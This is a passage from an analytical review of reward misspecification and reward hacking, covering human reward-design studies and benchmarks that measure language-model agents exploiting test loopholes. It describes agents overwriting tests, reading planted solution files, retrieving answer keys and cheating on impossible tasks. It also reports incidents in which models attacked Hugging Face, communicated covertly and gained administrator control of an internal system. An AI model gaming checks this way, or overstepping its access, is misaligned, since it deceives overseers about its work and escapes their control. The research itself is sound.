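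This is above 0.5 for distances up to 5 steps and below 0.5 from 6 steps on. The formula ignores discounting and the end of the episode at step 200, and it assumes that a drink always leaves the agent free of thirst for that step. If thirst can return during the same step, staying earns 0.445 instead of 0.5 and the change comes between 6 and 7 steps, but the results for 3 and 9 steps stay the same.

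Changing one number would have fixed the reward for this comparison. If being hungry but not thirsty earned 0 instead of 0.5, staying at the water would earn nothing, while travelling 9 steps for food would still average about 0.20 per step. No two states would have swapped rank. A designer's ranking of the states therefore doesn't by itself determine what the agent will do. The size of each reward and how long the agent can collect it also matter.

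This exploit is also much easier to find than a boat's loop through a lagoon. An agent that has just learned to drink only has to keep drinking, whereas eating requires a journey that often fails. A weak agent might therefore stay at the water even under rewards that would lead a perfect agent to travel for food.

### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, then sorted 990 short summaries of their statements into themes. They conclude that the main cause of invalid rewards was a habit of judging each state on its own. Most participants (83 percent) decided which states were better or worse and assigned numbers accordingly. Only 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate over time, although the agent maximises the total.

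Another participant, P25, ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best and being both as worst, and considered avoiding thirst more important than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under it was to drink forever. The published rewards that favour a crash over staying parked have a similar problem. A small bonus for each step of progress and a penalty for a collision both seem reasonable, but enough bonuses can add up to more than the penalty.

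This explanation is plausible, but the habit doesn't always lead to failure. If 25 of the 30 participants ranked states and 14 submitted a reward that was valid even in the hardest layout, at least nine must have done both. Booth and colleagues also didn't randomly choose some participants to be told to think about totals, so they can't say how many failures that advice would have prevented.

P23's case suggests that advice alone might not be enough. Booth and colleagues quote this participant as one of the few who understood that rewards accumulate. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward P23 submitted contains such a term. The submitted reward works when the food is close, so P23 may have believed that the higher reward for eating would outweigh the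 term. Checking this requires a calculation for the longest route, which is hard to do in one's head.

A reward can also be correct and still work badly with a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* when it suits the algorithm or settings its designer used but does worse than an alternative across a wider range of algorithms or settings. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68 percent) had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one algorithm averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode with a reward that participant P20 dropped, but 0.2 with P20's final choice.

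The 68 percent figure depends on a generous rule. "Clearly" means by at least 4 steps per episode out of 200, and a rejected reward counts if it beats the final choice under just one algorithm. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical final choice faced roughly nine comparisons. The result shows that designers often pass over rewards that would suit another algorithm better, which is a different problem from rewarding the wrong behaviour.

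### Training agents on practitioners' rewards

Two later studies trained agents on rewards that practitioners had chosen or adjusted. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty, aiming to match an expert's ranking of 12 sample episodes. The researchers trained agents on both rewards to see which worked better. Without further help, participants picked the better one 65 percent of the time on average, and six of the 11 did no better than chance.

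They improved to 93 percent when they also saw an alignment score for each reward. If no outcomes are tied, the score is the number of pairs of outcomes that the reward and the expert rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. In the driving example with rewards of 10, 0 and −50, a success, a parked car, a crash and the gamble with a 10 percent chance of a crash form six pairs. A cautious person would disagree with the reward on only one pair, preferring to stay parked rather than take the gamble, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

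Muslimani and colleagues deliberately selected rewards that ranked states by their immediate appeal, the habit that had misled participants in the earlier study, so the 65 percent doesn't describe ordinary reward design. They took the rewards from that study's data and rescaled some of them. The better of two rewards may also still be a bad one.

A study of the game Lunar Lander is closer to practitioners' usual work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with a master's degree or PhD to set the weights of eight reward terms so that a spacecraft would land between two flags. Five saw the total reward for each sample flight, and the other six also saw the alignment score. The researchers then trained five agents on each person's final reward and tested them in 125 landings.

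Agents trained on the rewards of the five unaided practitioners landed on the pad in 20 percent of attempts on average, compared with 63 percent for the other group. The published standard error for the unaided group is also 20 percentage points. With only five success rates, that combination is possible only if one person's agents landed almost every time and the other four people's agents almost never did. So about four of five experienced practitioners ended up with a reward that didn't produce the intended behaviour, after adjusting their weights 50 times on average.

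Five people are too few for a reliable rate, and these five couldn't train an agent to test their ideas, as most designers would. Muslimani and colleagues report how often the agents landed, but not how much of the practitioners' own reward they earned. A failed landing could therefore come from an agent that exploited its reward by hovering, because hovering earned more reward than landing, or from one that crashed because it never learned to fly.

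## Loopholes in tests for language-model agents, planted and unplanted

In most of the experiments described so far, agents trained on the flawed reward itself. Researchers studying language-model agents usually give an already trained model a task whose grading has a weakness, then count the attempts in which the model exploits that weakness. The model has never trained on that test's score, and its parameters do not change during the test.

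A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, such as one that opens a file or runs a program, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits its work. A grader, often a set of automatic tests, then scores the submission. That score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is how well the work does what the user asked.

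### Training on a flaw and meeting one in a test

*SimHack* (2026) describes language models trained to write code using rewards with a known loophole. In one set of 992 programming problems, used in 31 training configurations, the model can earn the reward by solving the problem or by overwriting the checks. In another set of 950, the model can see example tests and write code that works only for those examples. This second set was used in 20 training runs, with ten random starting points for each model. As in the 2022 study, each result comes from a model that had the chance to learn the exploit.

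Training can make a rare exploit common. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and each training update raises the odds of exploiting it by 5 percent because those attempts score higher. After about 140 updates, the model exploits the flaw in half of its attempts. Without further training, the same model would stay at 1 in 1,000, and a test of 100 attempts would show no exploitation nine times out of ten. A low rate in a test is therefore poor evidence that a model wouldn't learn to exploit the same flaw if it were trained on it.

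If a finished model tends to exploit loopholes in a test, that tendency must come from earlier training, perhaps on other flawed rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, distinguish this "deployment-time specification gaming" from exploitation learned while training on the flawed reward itself. The wording of the task and the visibility of the loophole also affect how often a model exploits it, so two tests of the same model can give very different rates.

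### Planted answers in text games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, by giving the agent access to a mock file system. In the 13 single-player games, one file contains the solution. Five of those games can also have a bug in their rules. In the eight two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the agent add to what the opponent reads. Because the researchers know where every loophole is, software can record each use without a human or another model judging it.

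They count exploitation per *trajectory*, a series of games in which the agent remembers the earlier ones. A trajectory counts as exploitative if it contains an exploit in any game. For their main comparison, they ran 12 models through five trajectories of three games in each environment.

| Planted loophole | Average share of trajectories with exploitation | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
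| File containing the solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Bug in the rules | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| File revealing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| File that changes what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

Averaged over the four loopholes, the rate ranged from 8.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. But a model's rank depends heavily on the loophole. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for bugs in the rules and the highest for changing what the opponent reads.

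A separate experiment used longer trajectories of ten Wordle games, with the answer planted in a file. Three models each played 20 trajectories. They often played several games before first exploiting the loophole, and after that they almost always exploited it again. Two other models never exploited it in this experiment.

A short test can miss exploits that a model discovers late. In a hypothetical case, half of all trajectories have an exploit in the sixth game and every game after that, and the other half have none. A ten-game test would show exploitation in 50 percent of trajectories and 25 percent of games, but a three-game test of the same model would show none.

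The repetition doesn't prove that a first exploit makes the next one more likely, because some trajectories may be more prone to exploits from the start. For example, if 5 of 20 trajectories contain an exploit in every game and the other 15 contain none, the overall rate is 25 percent, but the rate after a previous exploit is 100 percent. Memory probably does contribute, since an agent that has found the file once can open it again with a single command.

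The detection rule counts opening the solution file as exploitation, even though the standard instructions don't forbid the agent from looking at other files. Roth and colleagues point to reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them, but they accept that an agent might open a file while exploring, or that a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. Although the rates are exact for the recorded actions, they therefore only approximate how often agents exploit loopholes.

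### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. It used programming tasks from SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which contains short, self-contained problems. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written task.

The *one-off* version changes a single expected answer. If the task is to double a number, the altered test might require 5 for an input of 2. The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so the program would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Zhong and colleagues tell agents to follow the written task and, in the main experiments, also to stop and report a faulty test. They therefore count every pass as cheating.

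Each version has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 3 of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9 percent).

These rates cover only impossible tasks. If 5 percent of a project's tasks had tests that were wrong in this way, and a model cheated on 76 percent of those tasks and on no others, it would cheat on 3.8 percent of all its tasks.

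The experiment also shows that a test which rejects correct answers lowers an honest agent's score but creates a loophole only if some other behaviour passes. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero, even though the tests were just as wrong as before. When agents could read the tests but not change them, some could still write code that treated the tested cases differently from all others. To count the loopholes in a benchmark, an audit therefore has to establish what an agent can do to pass, as well as which tests are faulty.

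Deliberately altered tests also need checking. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8 percent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones because either the original repair or an empty change still passed. They couldn't check LiveCodeBench this way because they had no standard solutions for it. A few faulty alterations in LiveCodeBench could account for all three of GPT-5's passes on the one-off tasks there, but not for its much higher pass rate on SWE-bench.

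The wording of the instructions can change the result enormously.

| Change to the set-up | Model | Conflicting tasks | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
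| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

All the LiveCodeBench prompts forbade changing the tests. The strictest one also told the model to look for faulty tests, to stop if it found one, and not to tailor its code to pass. The drop from 92 to 1 percent therefore shows how often GPT-5 follows specific instructions about a problem its user has anticipated. Users seldom know which of their tests are wrong, so they can't rely on having given the right instructions.

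Feedback had a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions, and reporting the failed tests after each one, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent. It also raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent, so removing the feedback would also lower honest performance somewhat.

### Shortcuts that compete with an honest solution

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly. The tasks included cleaning a dataset, tracing a fault through a log, speeding up a program and rebuilding records from damaged files. The agent could also take shortcuts by skipping required work, using information meant for the grader or altering the measurement. Software checks the agent's recorded actions for these shortcuts and grades the answer separately, so an attempt can be both correct and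 exploitative.

These loopholes are planted only in a loose sense. Thaman designed the tasks to have shortcuts, but says the standard set-up copies common testing practice and adds no further weaknesses. Agents can often read a grader's scripts and other files.

Exploitation rates ranged from 0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The published confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored evaluations per model, which would be the total from 40 task instances with six scored steps each plus 35 longer chains of tasks. With that many evaluations, 13.9 percent is about 38 exploits, and a model with no observed exploits could still have a true rate of up to 1.3 percent.

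The rates could also be too low because the software might miss exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs. But even if 6 percent of unflagged runs contained an exploit, the chance of finding none in a sample of 50 would be about 5 percent. The average exploitation rate across the 13 models is 4.6 percent, so the check can't rule out that the software misses as many exploits as it finds.

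In a harder version of the tasks, the shortcuts stayed the same but honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploitation rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be convincing alone, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be due to chance. Roth and colleagues also found more exploitation in most of their games after making them harder.

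Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with models cheating more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. The results probably differ because the studies made different things difficult. In Thaman's tasks, extra difficulty adds work to the honest solution without making the shortcut harder. An impossible SWE-bench task cannot be passed honestly, and an agent may have to understand a complicated project before it can cheat. More difficulty should raise exploitation if it adds mainly to the honest work, and lower it if it also makes the exploit harder.

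#### Longer chains of tasks

Thaman also joined tasks into chains in which each step needs the results of earlier ones. Exploitation was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data or limits hidden from the agent. Before that, the agent can mostly verify its own work. This difference in the tasks plausibly explains the jump, whereas the abrupt shifts in the 2022 study came with changes in the agents.

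However, the evidence for where the jump occurs is thin. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so the 13 models attempted only 65 five-step chains in total. The average exploitation rate at that length was 8.1 percent, or about five chains. If a few chains had turned out differently, the jump could have appeared at another length or looked gradual.

#### Closing the openings

A hardened version of the test protected the grader, removed unnecessary files, randomised intermediate results and verified each step. Across all models and tasks, exploitation fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2 against 82.8 percent). Protecting the grader was the most effective single measure and reduced exploitation to 3.8 percent.

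The 6.5 percent baseline is higher than the 4.6 percent average of the 13 main rates, so the hardening experiment probably used a different mix of tasks. Its two conditions can still be compared with each other. The models didn't change between them, so the reduction came entirely from changes to the environment, which means that a model's exploitation rate depends partly on the test.

### What reasoning training adds

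The clearest contrast in Thaman's results is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tests in 0.6 percent of evaluations, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four groups of tasks.

Reinforcement learning may well be the cause, but the two models differ in everything that happened after their initial training. V3 was trained on example answers that may have discouraged shortcuts, and R1-Zero's lack of that training would then explain part of the gap.

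Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Their tests cover eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent can improve its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers.

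Exploitation rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent of its earlier rate. A 170 percent increase could be a rise from 1 to 2.7 percent or from 20 to 54 percent, so these figures don't show how common exploitation was. The average relative increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the other settings. The training data for all the reasoning models included mathematics and coding problems, which may explain the difference.

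One pair of models allows a rough comparison with Thaman's result. The rate was 56 percent higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, whereas Thaman's rate for R1-Zero was about 23 times that for V3. In both comparisons the reasoning model had the higher rate, but the size of the difference evidently depends on the exact model and the tests.

Some of the increase could come from the later models being more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to reach the exploit. They also can't tell whether reasoning training rewarded similar exploits or only taught a way of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. The test results would be a delayed effect of flawed training rewards only if training had rewarded similar exploits.

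Raising a model's reasoning effort during the test had a weaker effect. All six models exploited loopholes more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation.

The scoring method creates a slight upward bias in the customer service and email settings. For customer service, the exploitation rate is the share of angry customers who don't get the feedback link minus the share of friendly ones who don't, with negative results counted as zero. If a model leaves out the link at random half the time and has 100 conversations with each kind of customer, the difference has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Counting negative differences as zero makes the average rate about 2.8 percent, even though the model treats both groups alike. The email setting uses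 the same kind of calculation. This bias could produce a small nonzero rate, but not a consistent rise across four pairs of models.

### Loopholes that nobody planted

Loopholes also turn up in tests that researchers built to measure ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published several cases in June 2025. Roth and colleagues report that METR found OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

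METR also tried adding different instructions to a task. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| Instructions | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

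Exploitation remained common in this task despite these general requests, but the table is not enough to conclude that asking for the intended method makes exploitation more likely. If METR made 20 attempts with each wording, the rates of 95 and 70 percent would correspond to 19 and 14 attempts, and their 95 percent Wilson intervals, 76 to 99 percent and 48 to 85 percent, would overlap.

METR found similar behaviour in 2026. According to Rogero's account of METR's report on February and March, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80 percent of attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. This figure includes failed exploits, while the rates in *ImpossibleBench* count only successful ones. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR did not consider the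 results a reliable measure of the model's capabilities.

The most serious case followed in July, when OpenAI models taking a test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58 percent) joined the attack. Because the agents exchanged messages and influenced one another, the incident is closer to a single observation than to 1,200 separate attempts for estimating how often such attacks happen.

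*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluating language models, describes cases METR reported as examples from particular tasks and set-ups, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is. That seems right even for cases with a clear denominator, since RE-Bench, for example, is not a random sample of the work people give o3.

#### When the tests work but the answer is public

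In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, examined attempts at SWE-bench Pro, another set of repairs to real software. According to Rogero, a second model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and classified 63 percent of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. That is a share of the successes, so if 70 percent of the attempts had succeeded, for example, successful attempts with a retrieved solution would make up 44 percent of all attempts.

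This can happen even when every test is sound, because a test can correctly accept a correct repair without showing who produced it. The loophole is the agent's access to the solution, so correcting the tests wouldn't close it. Whether retrieving the solution counts as exploitation depends on the purpose of the task. Retrieval invalidates a test of programming ability, but a user who only wants the bug fixed may be glad that the agent found an existing repair.

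The 63 percent also depends on the reviewing model's judgement. Zhong and colleagues found that automated reviewers caught only 42 to 65 percent of known cheating on their SWE-bench tasks. Retrieval may be easier or harder to recognise than the cheating in that experiment, so we can't use those percentages to correct Cursor's result.

In another case from 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to recover the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research, by working out which test it was taking. Rogero reports two successful and sixteen failed attempts, but there is no usable denominator for calculating a rate.

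#### Counting exploits instead of attempts

*Open-Endedness Bench* (October 2026) counts exploits per run. Its agents improve a model's score on a benchmark, partly by writing training data. The usual exploit was to check which test questions the model failed and write training examples to cover them. Some agents instead repeated the training with different random starting points and kept the best score.

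GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 exploits per run, Kimi K3 averaged 0.8, and two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1. These averages don't show what share of runs contained an exploit. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 together had 24 exploits, which implies ten runs each if they had equal numbers of runs. GLM-5.2's 16 exploits could then have been spread over all ten runs or concentrated in a few.

How often agents exploited loopholes depended as much on the task as on the model. Automatic checks flagged most runs on BFCL, a test of how well models use software functions, and the auditors agreed with most of those flags. On the mathematics test AIME 2025, no agent exploited anything. An average exploitation rate across several tasks would therefore depend mainly on how many of them had a loophole.

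### Whether stronger models exploit more

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that Cursor also found more exploitation in stronger models, except among GPT models. In each study, one company's models did not follow the general trend, which suggests that training can offset any increase in cheating that comes with capability.

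Thaman's results fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate (88.5 and 87.9 percent), but their exploitation rates were 0 and 11.8 percent. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation is only about 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models. In the text games, too, the strongest and weakest models both had low exploitation rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often in games without exploitation (58.3 percent) and Gemma 4 31B least often (39.6 percent), yet their exploitation rates were 9.5 and 9.0 percent.

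*SpecBench* found less of what it calls reward hacking in stronger models, but it measures something different. It has 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests of individual features, while a hidden set of tests checks whether the features work together, as the written task requires. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

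**gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed**

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100 percent minus the hidden score. A model that programs better earns a higher hidden score, so its gap is smaller almost automatically. The result shows people who rely on visible tests how much those tests overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't show that stronger models take fewer of the shortcuts available to them.

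Most gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from incomplete programs. In one database task, the program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because it handled each feature separately and couldn't combine them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate exploitation, which they found to be rare. If a weak model couldn't have written a better program, it didn't give up any true reward to get its visible score.

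The gap also grew with the size of the task. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation, however. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points in the database task but increased it by 25 points in a task that required a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the computer.

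The compiler task also produced a clear case of exploitation. An agent first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the version with the higher visible score, so it chose the lookup program. That choice raised the proxy reward by 44 percentage points and lowered the true reward by 43, although no parameters changed. Researchers testing finished models can therefore recreate some of the pressure of training by letting an agent make many versions and keeping the one that scores best.

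## Whether planted flaws resemble accidental ones, and how far the rates compare

Flaws in the rewards people write for real projects are accidental. Exploitation rates from planted flaws are useful to these people only if agents respond to both kinds of flaw in much the same way. None of the experiments described so far tests this.

### What makes two flaws alike

A planted flaw can resemble an accidental one in some ways and not in others. The two can differ in the kind of error (such as a badly chosen weight, a missing term or a coding mistake), in the size of the gap between proxy and true reward, and in how easily an agent reaches the exploit. Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward falls more often when the gap is wide. In Hungry Thirsty, an agent only had to keep drinking to exploit the flaw, while the cars in the highway merge stayed on the ramp only when a larger network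 controlled them.

These properties affect whether an agent exploits a flaw. How long the flaw stays in use depends more on how easily someone watching a few runs would notice the exploit, and on whether the designer would fix the flaw after the first failed run. Even an obvious exploit can survive if the designer doesn't know what to change or sees nothing wrong with the behaviour.

### Planted flaws that designers also make

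The kinds of flaw in the 2022 study all have close counterparts in real rewards. The published driving reward is misweighted, because it gives up to 1 point per step for speed and deducts only 10 for a collision. Pan and colleagues cite YouTube as an example of an ontological flaw, because optimising for watch time led the company to overemphasise it and harm user satisfaction. They also cite a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly, because the reward had no penalty for leaving the play area. That is close to a flaw of scope, since the reward made sense only inside the area where the designers expected the game to happen.

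Omissions are common too. All ten driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail omitted something that matters, as the COVID proxy omits political cost.

The planted proxies also mostly correlated positively with the true reward, with only one negative correlation among the four cases tested. This makes them more realistic, because designers choose a proxy that seems to track their goal. But a positive correlation is weak evidence that a proxy resembles a real mistake, since an even blend of the true reward and random numbers would usually have one too, and no designer would write that.

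### How selection and debugging change the mix

Researchers have little reason to test a flaw they expect to have no effect, such as a weight that is wrong by 2 percent. The choice of task also matters, because a flaw does more damage when the designer's aims conflict, and Pan and colleagues looked for tasks with several aims to balance. If gentle driving also gave the shortest commutes, a traffic reward could ignore acceleration and still produce gentle driving.

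In ordinary projects, debugging then removes many of the flaws that show up early. In the Hungry Thirsty study, Booth and colleagues report that half of the participants mentioned noticing an error at least once before they changed their reward. Of the 16 final rewards that failed, 11 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed only when they were further apart. The other five failed even in the easier layouts. So most of the surviving flaws would not have shown up in some of the designer's own test runs.

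Some of the planted flaws would probably not have survived this kind of debugging. A video of the highway merge clearly shows that a car never leaves the ramp, and a designer who saw this would likely add a penalty for waiting. The glucose flaw is harder to notice because the patient's blood sugar looks fine, and the problem appears only when someone adds up the cost of treatment. A designer who forgot about politics might not object to early COVID restrictions either. It is unclear how visible the exploits of the other two traffic proxies were.

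Debugging can also fail, even at a company with plenty of staff and money. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It removed the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

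Many accidental flaws don't come from the reward formula. In Riverraid, a simulator bug kept the plane at the start of the level. In Irpan's story about the robot arm, someone forgot to fix a table in place. A researcher who plants flaws by editing the formula will never produce errors like these, although agents can exploit them just as well. The halted plane appeared in the 2022 study only because the experiment had an accidental flaw as well as the planted ones.

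### How many recorded bugs concern the reward

Records of real bugs can show which kinds of mistake developers make. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues examined 2,787 forum posts and GitHub items, such as bug reports and descriptions of code changes, with two researchers labelling each one. The counts in their classification add up to about 112 faults, of which 35 (31 percent) involve the reward.

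| Fault | Forum posts | GitHub | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the reward | 8 | 11 | 19 | 17% |
| Scaling or normalising the reward | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8% |
| Choice of discount factor | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6% |
| Everything else | 48 | 29 | 77 | 69% |
| All | 66 | 46 | 112 | 100% |

Not all 35 are misspecifications. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so many scaling faults only make learning slower or less stable. Capping rewards can change which policy is best, because a cap of 1 makes a 10-point target worth no more than a 1-point target. A poor discount factor can too, by making the agent ignore rewards too far in the future.

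The 19 faults in defining the reward are the closest match to the planted flaws. Fifteen are labeled "suboptimal reward function", which Thomas and colleagues illustrate with how hard it is to weight the reward for a four-legged robot that should move well without vibrating or wasting energy. This is close to misweighting. One reward didn't account for everything the agent might do, which resembles a flaw of scope. Another gave feedback too rarely, which makes learning difficult even if the reward perfectly describes the goal.

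The remaining two are mathematical slips in shaping. A safe way to add hints is to assign each situation a number, called its *potential*, and reward the agent at each step with the new potential minus the old one. If later rewards count in full, everything in between cancels:

**total of the hints = potential at the end − potential at the start**

The two developers had not set the potential to zero at the end. Doing so makes this total the same for every route from a given start, so the hints cannot change which policy is best.

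In an invented example, a car starts at rest and earns 10 for parking and 0 for crashing. To encourage the car to get moving, the designer sets the potential equal to its speed in metres per second. Parking still gives a total of 10, because the car ends at speed 0, but crashing at 15 metres per second gives 15, so the agent does better by crashing. If the final potential were fixed at zero, crashing would earn 0. The designer has the right aims and sensible weights but missed a condition that makes the method safe, and none of the three planted kinds describes that mistake well.

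#### Why another study found none

None of the 27 faults that Nikanjam and colleagues collected concerned reward design. Their study covered faults in writing the learning algorithm, while Thomas and colleagues concentrated on developers who use existing, reliable implementations. Those developers have fewer opportunities to make mistakes in the algorithm, so reward faults make up a larger share of their mistakes, even if they design rewards no worse than anyone else.

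The way researchers search for faults also affects which ones they find. Thomas and colleagues dropped forum posts without an accepted answer, posts without code and posts with "how" in the title. The title rule would have excluded a question such as "How should I balance speed and safety in my reward?", which also may not have a single correct answer to accept. In Nikanjam and colleagues' search, only 329 of 2,072 forum posts (16 percent) had an accepted answer.

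These filters didn't apply to GitHub, where faults in defining the reward made up 24 percent of the total (11 of 46), compared with 12 percent in the forums (8 of 66). We would expect this difference if the filters removed questions about reward design, but the numbers are small enough that it could be due to chance.

The categories are also somewhat uncertain. The labellers' agreement was 0.55 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.93 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is a common minimum standard. A reward labelled "suboptimal" may also have only slowed learning, without favouring the wrong behaviour.

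The 17 percent is therefore a share of recorded faults, not of all rewards. It shows that developers make mistakes similar to the planted ones, especially when balancing several terms, but we can't tell from it how many rewards contain such a mistake, because nobody counted the rewards that worked.

### A reversed sign and a preference for goblins

Two accidental flaws in the training of language models show how widely such flaws can differ. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to write text that people would rate highly, using a reward model and a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. If r is the predicted rating, the intended reward was

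**r − β × KL**

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A change to the code then reversed the sign of r. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and together the two reversals kept the text fluent. In effect, the model trained on −r − β × KL. The people rating the text had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit content, so that was what the model learned to write. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

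The preference part of this proxy is the exact opposite of the true reward, so any agent that learns at all will do harm. No one would plant such a flaw to test whether agents exploit it. Accidental flaws can therefore be cruder than any in the controlled experiments. They can also be easy to fix, since anyone who read a few samples here would have known something was wrong.

The other flaw was much subtler. Rogero summarises OpenAI's April 2026 account of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it scored responses that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar ones that did not. The models trained with it learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those models' responses, and the new models learned to do the same.

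When training repeats in this way, a small preference that is hardly noticeable in the first model can become obvious in a later one. Training with a KL penalty of weight β, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies the odds of a response by e<sup>b/β</sup> when that response earns an extra reward of b and is otherwise equally good. In an invented example, mentioning a creature earns an extra 0.1 and β is 0.05, so each round multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If 1 percent of responses mention a creature at first, and each round starts from the previous model and uses the same reward, the share rises to 7 percent after one round, 36 percent after two and 80 percent after three.

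Comparing these flaws with the highway merge and participant P23's reward in Hungry Thirsty shows no clear division between planted and accidental ones.

| | Highway merge | P23's reward | Reversed sign | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
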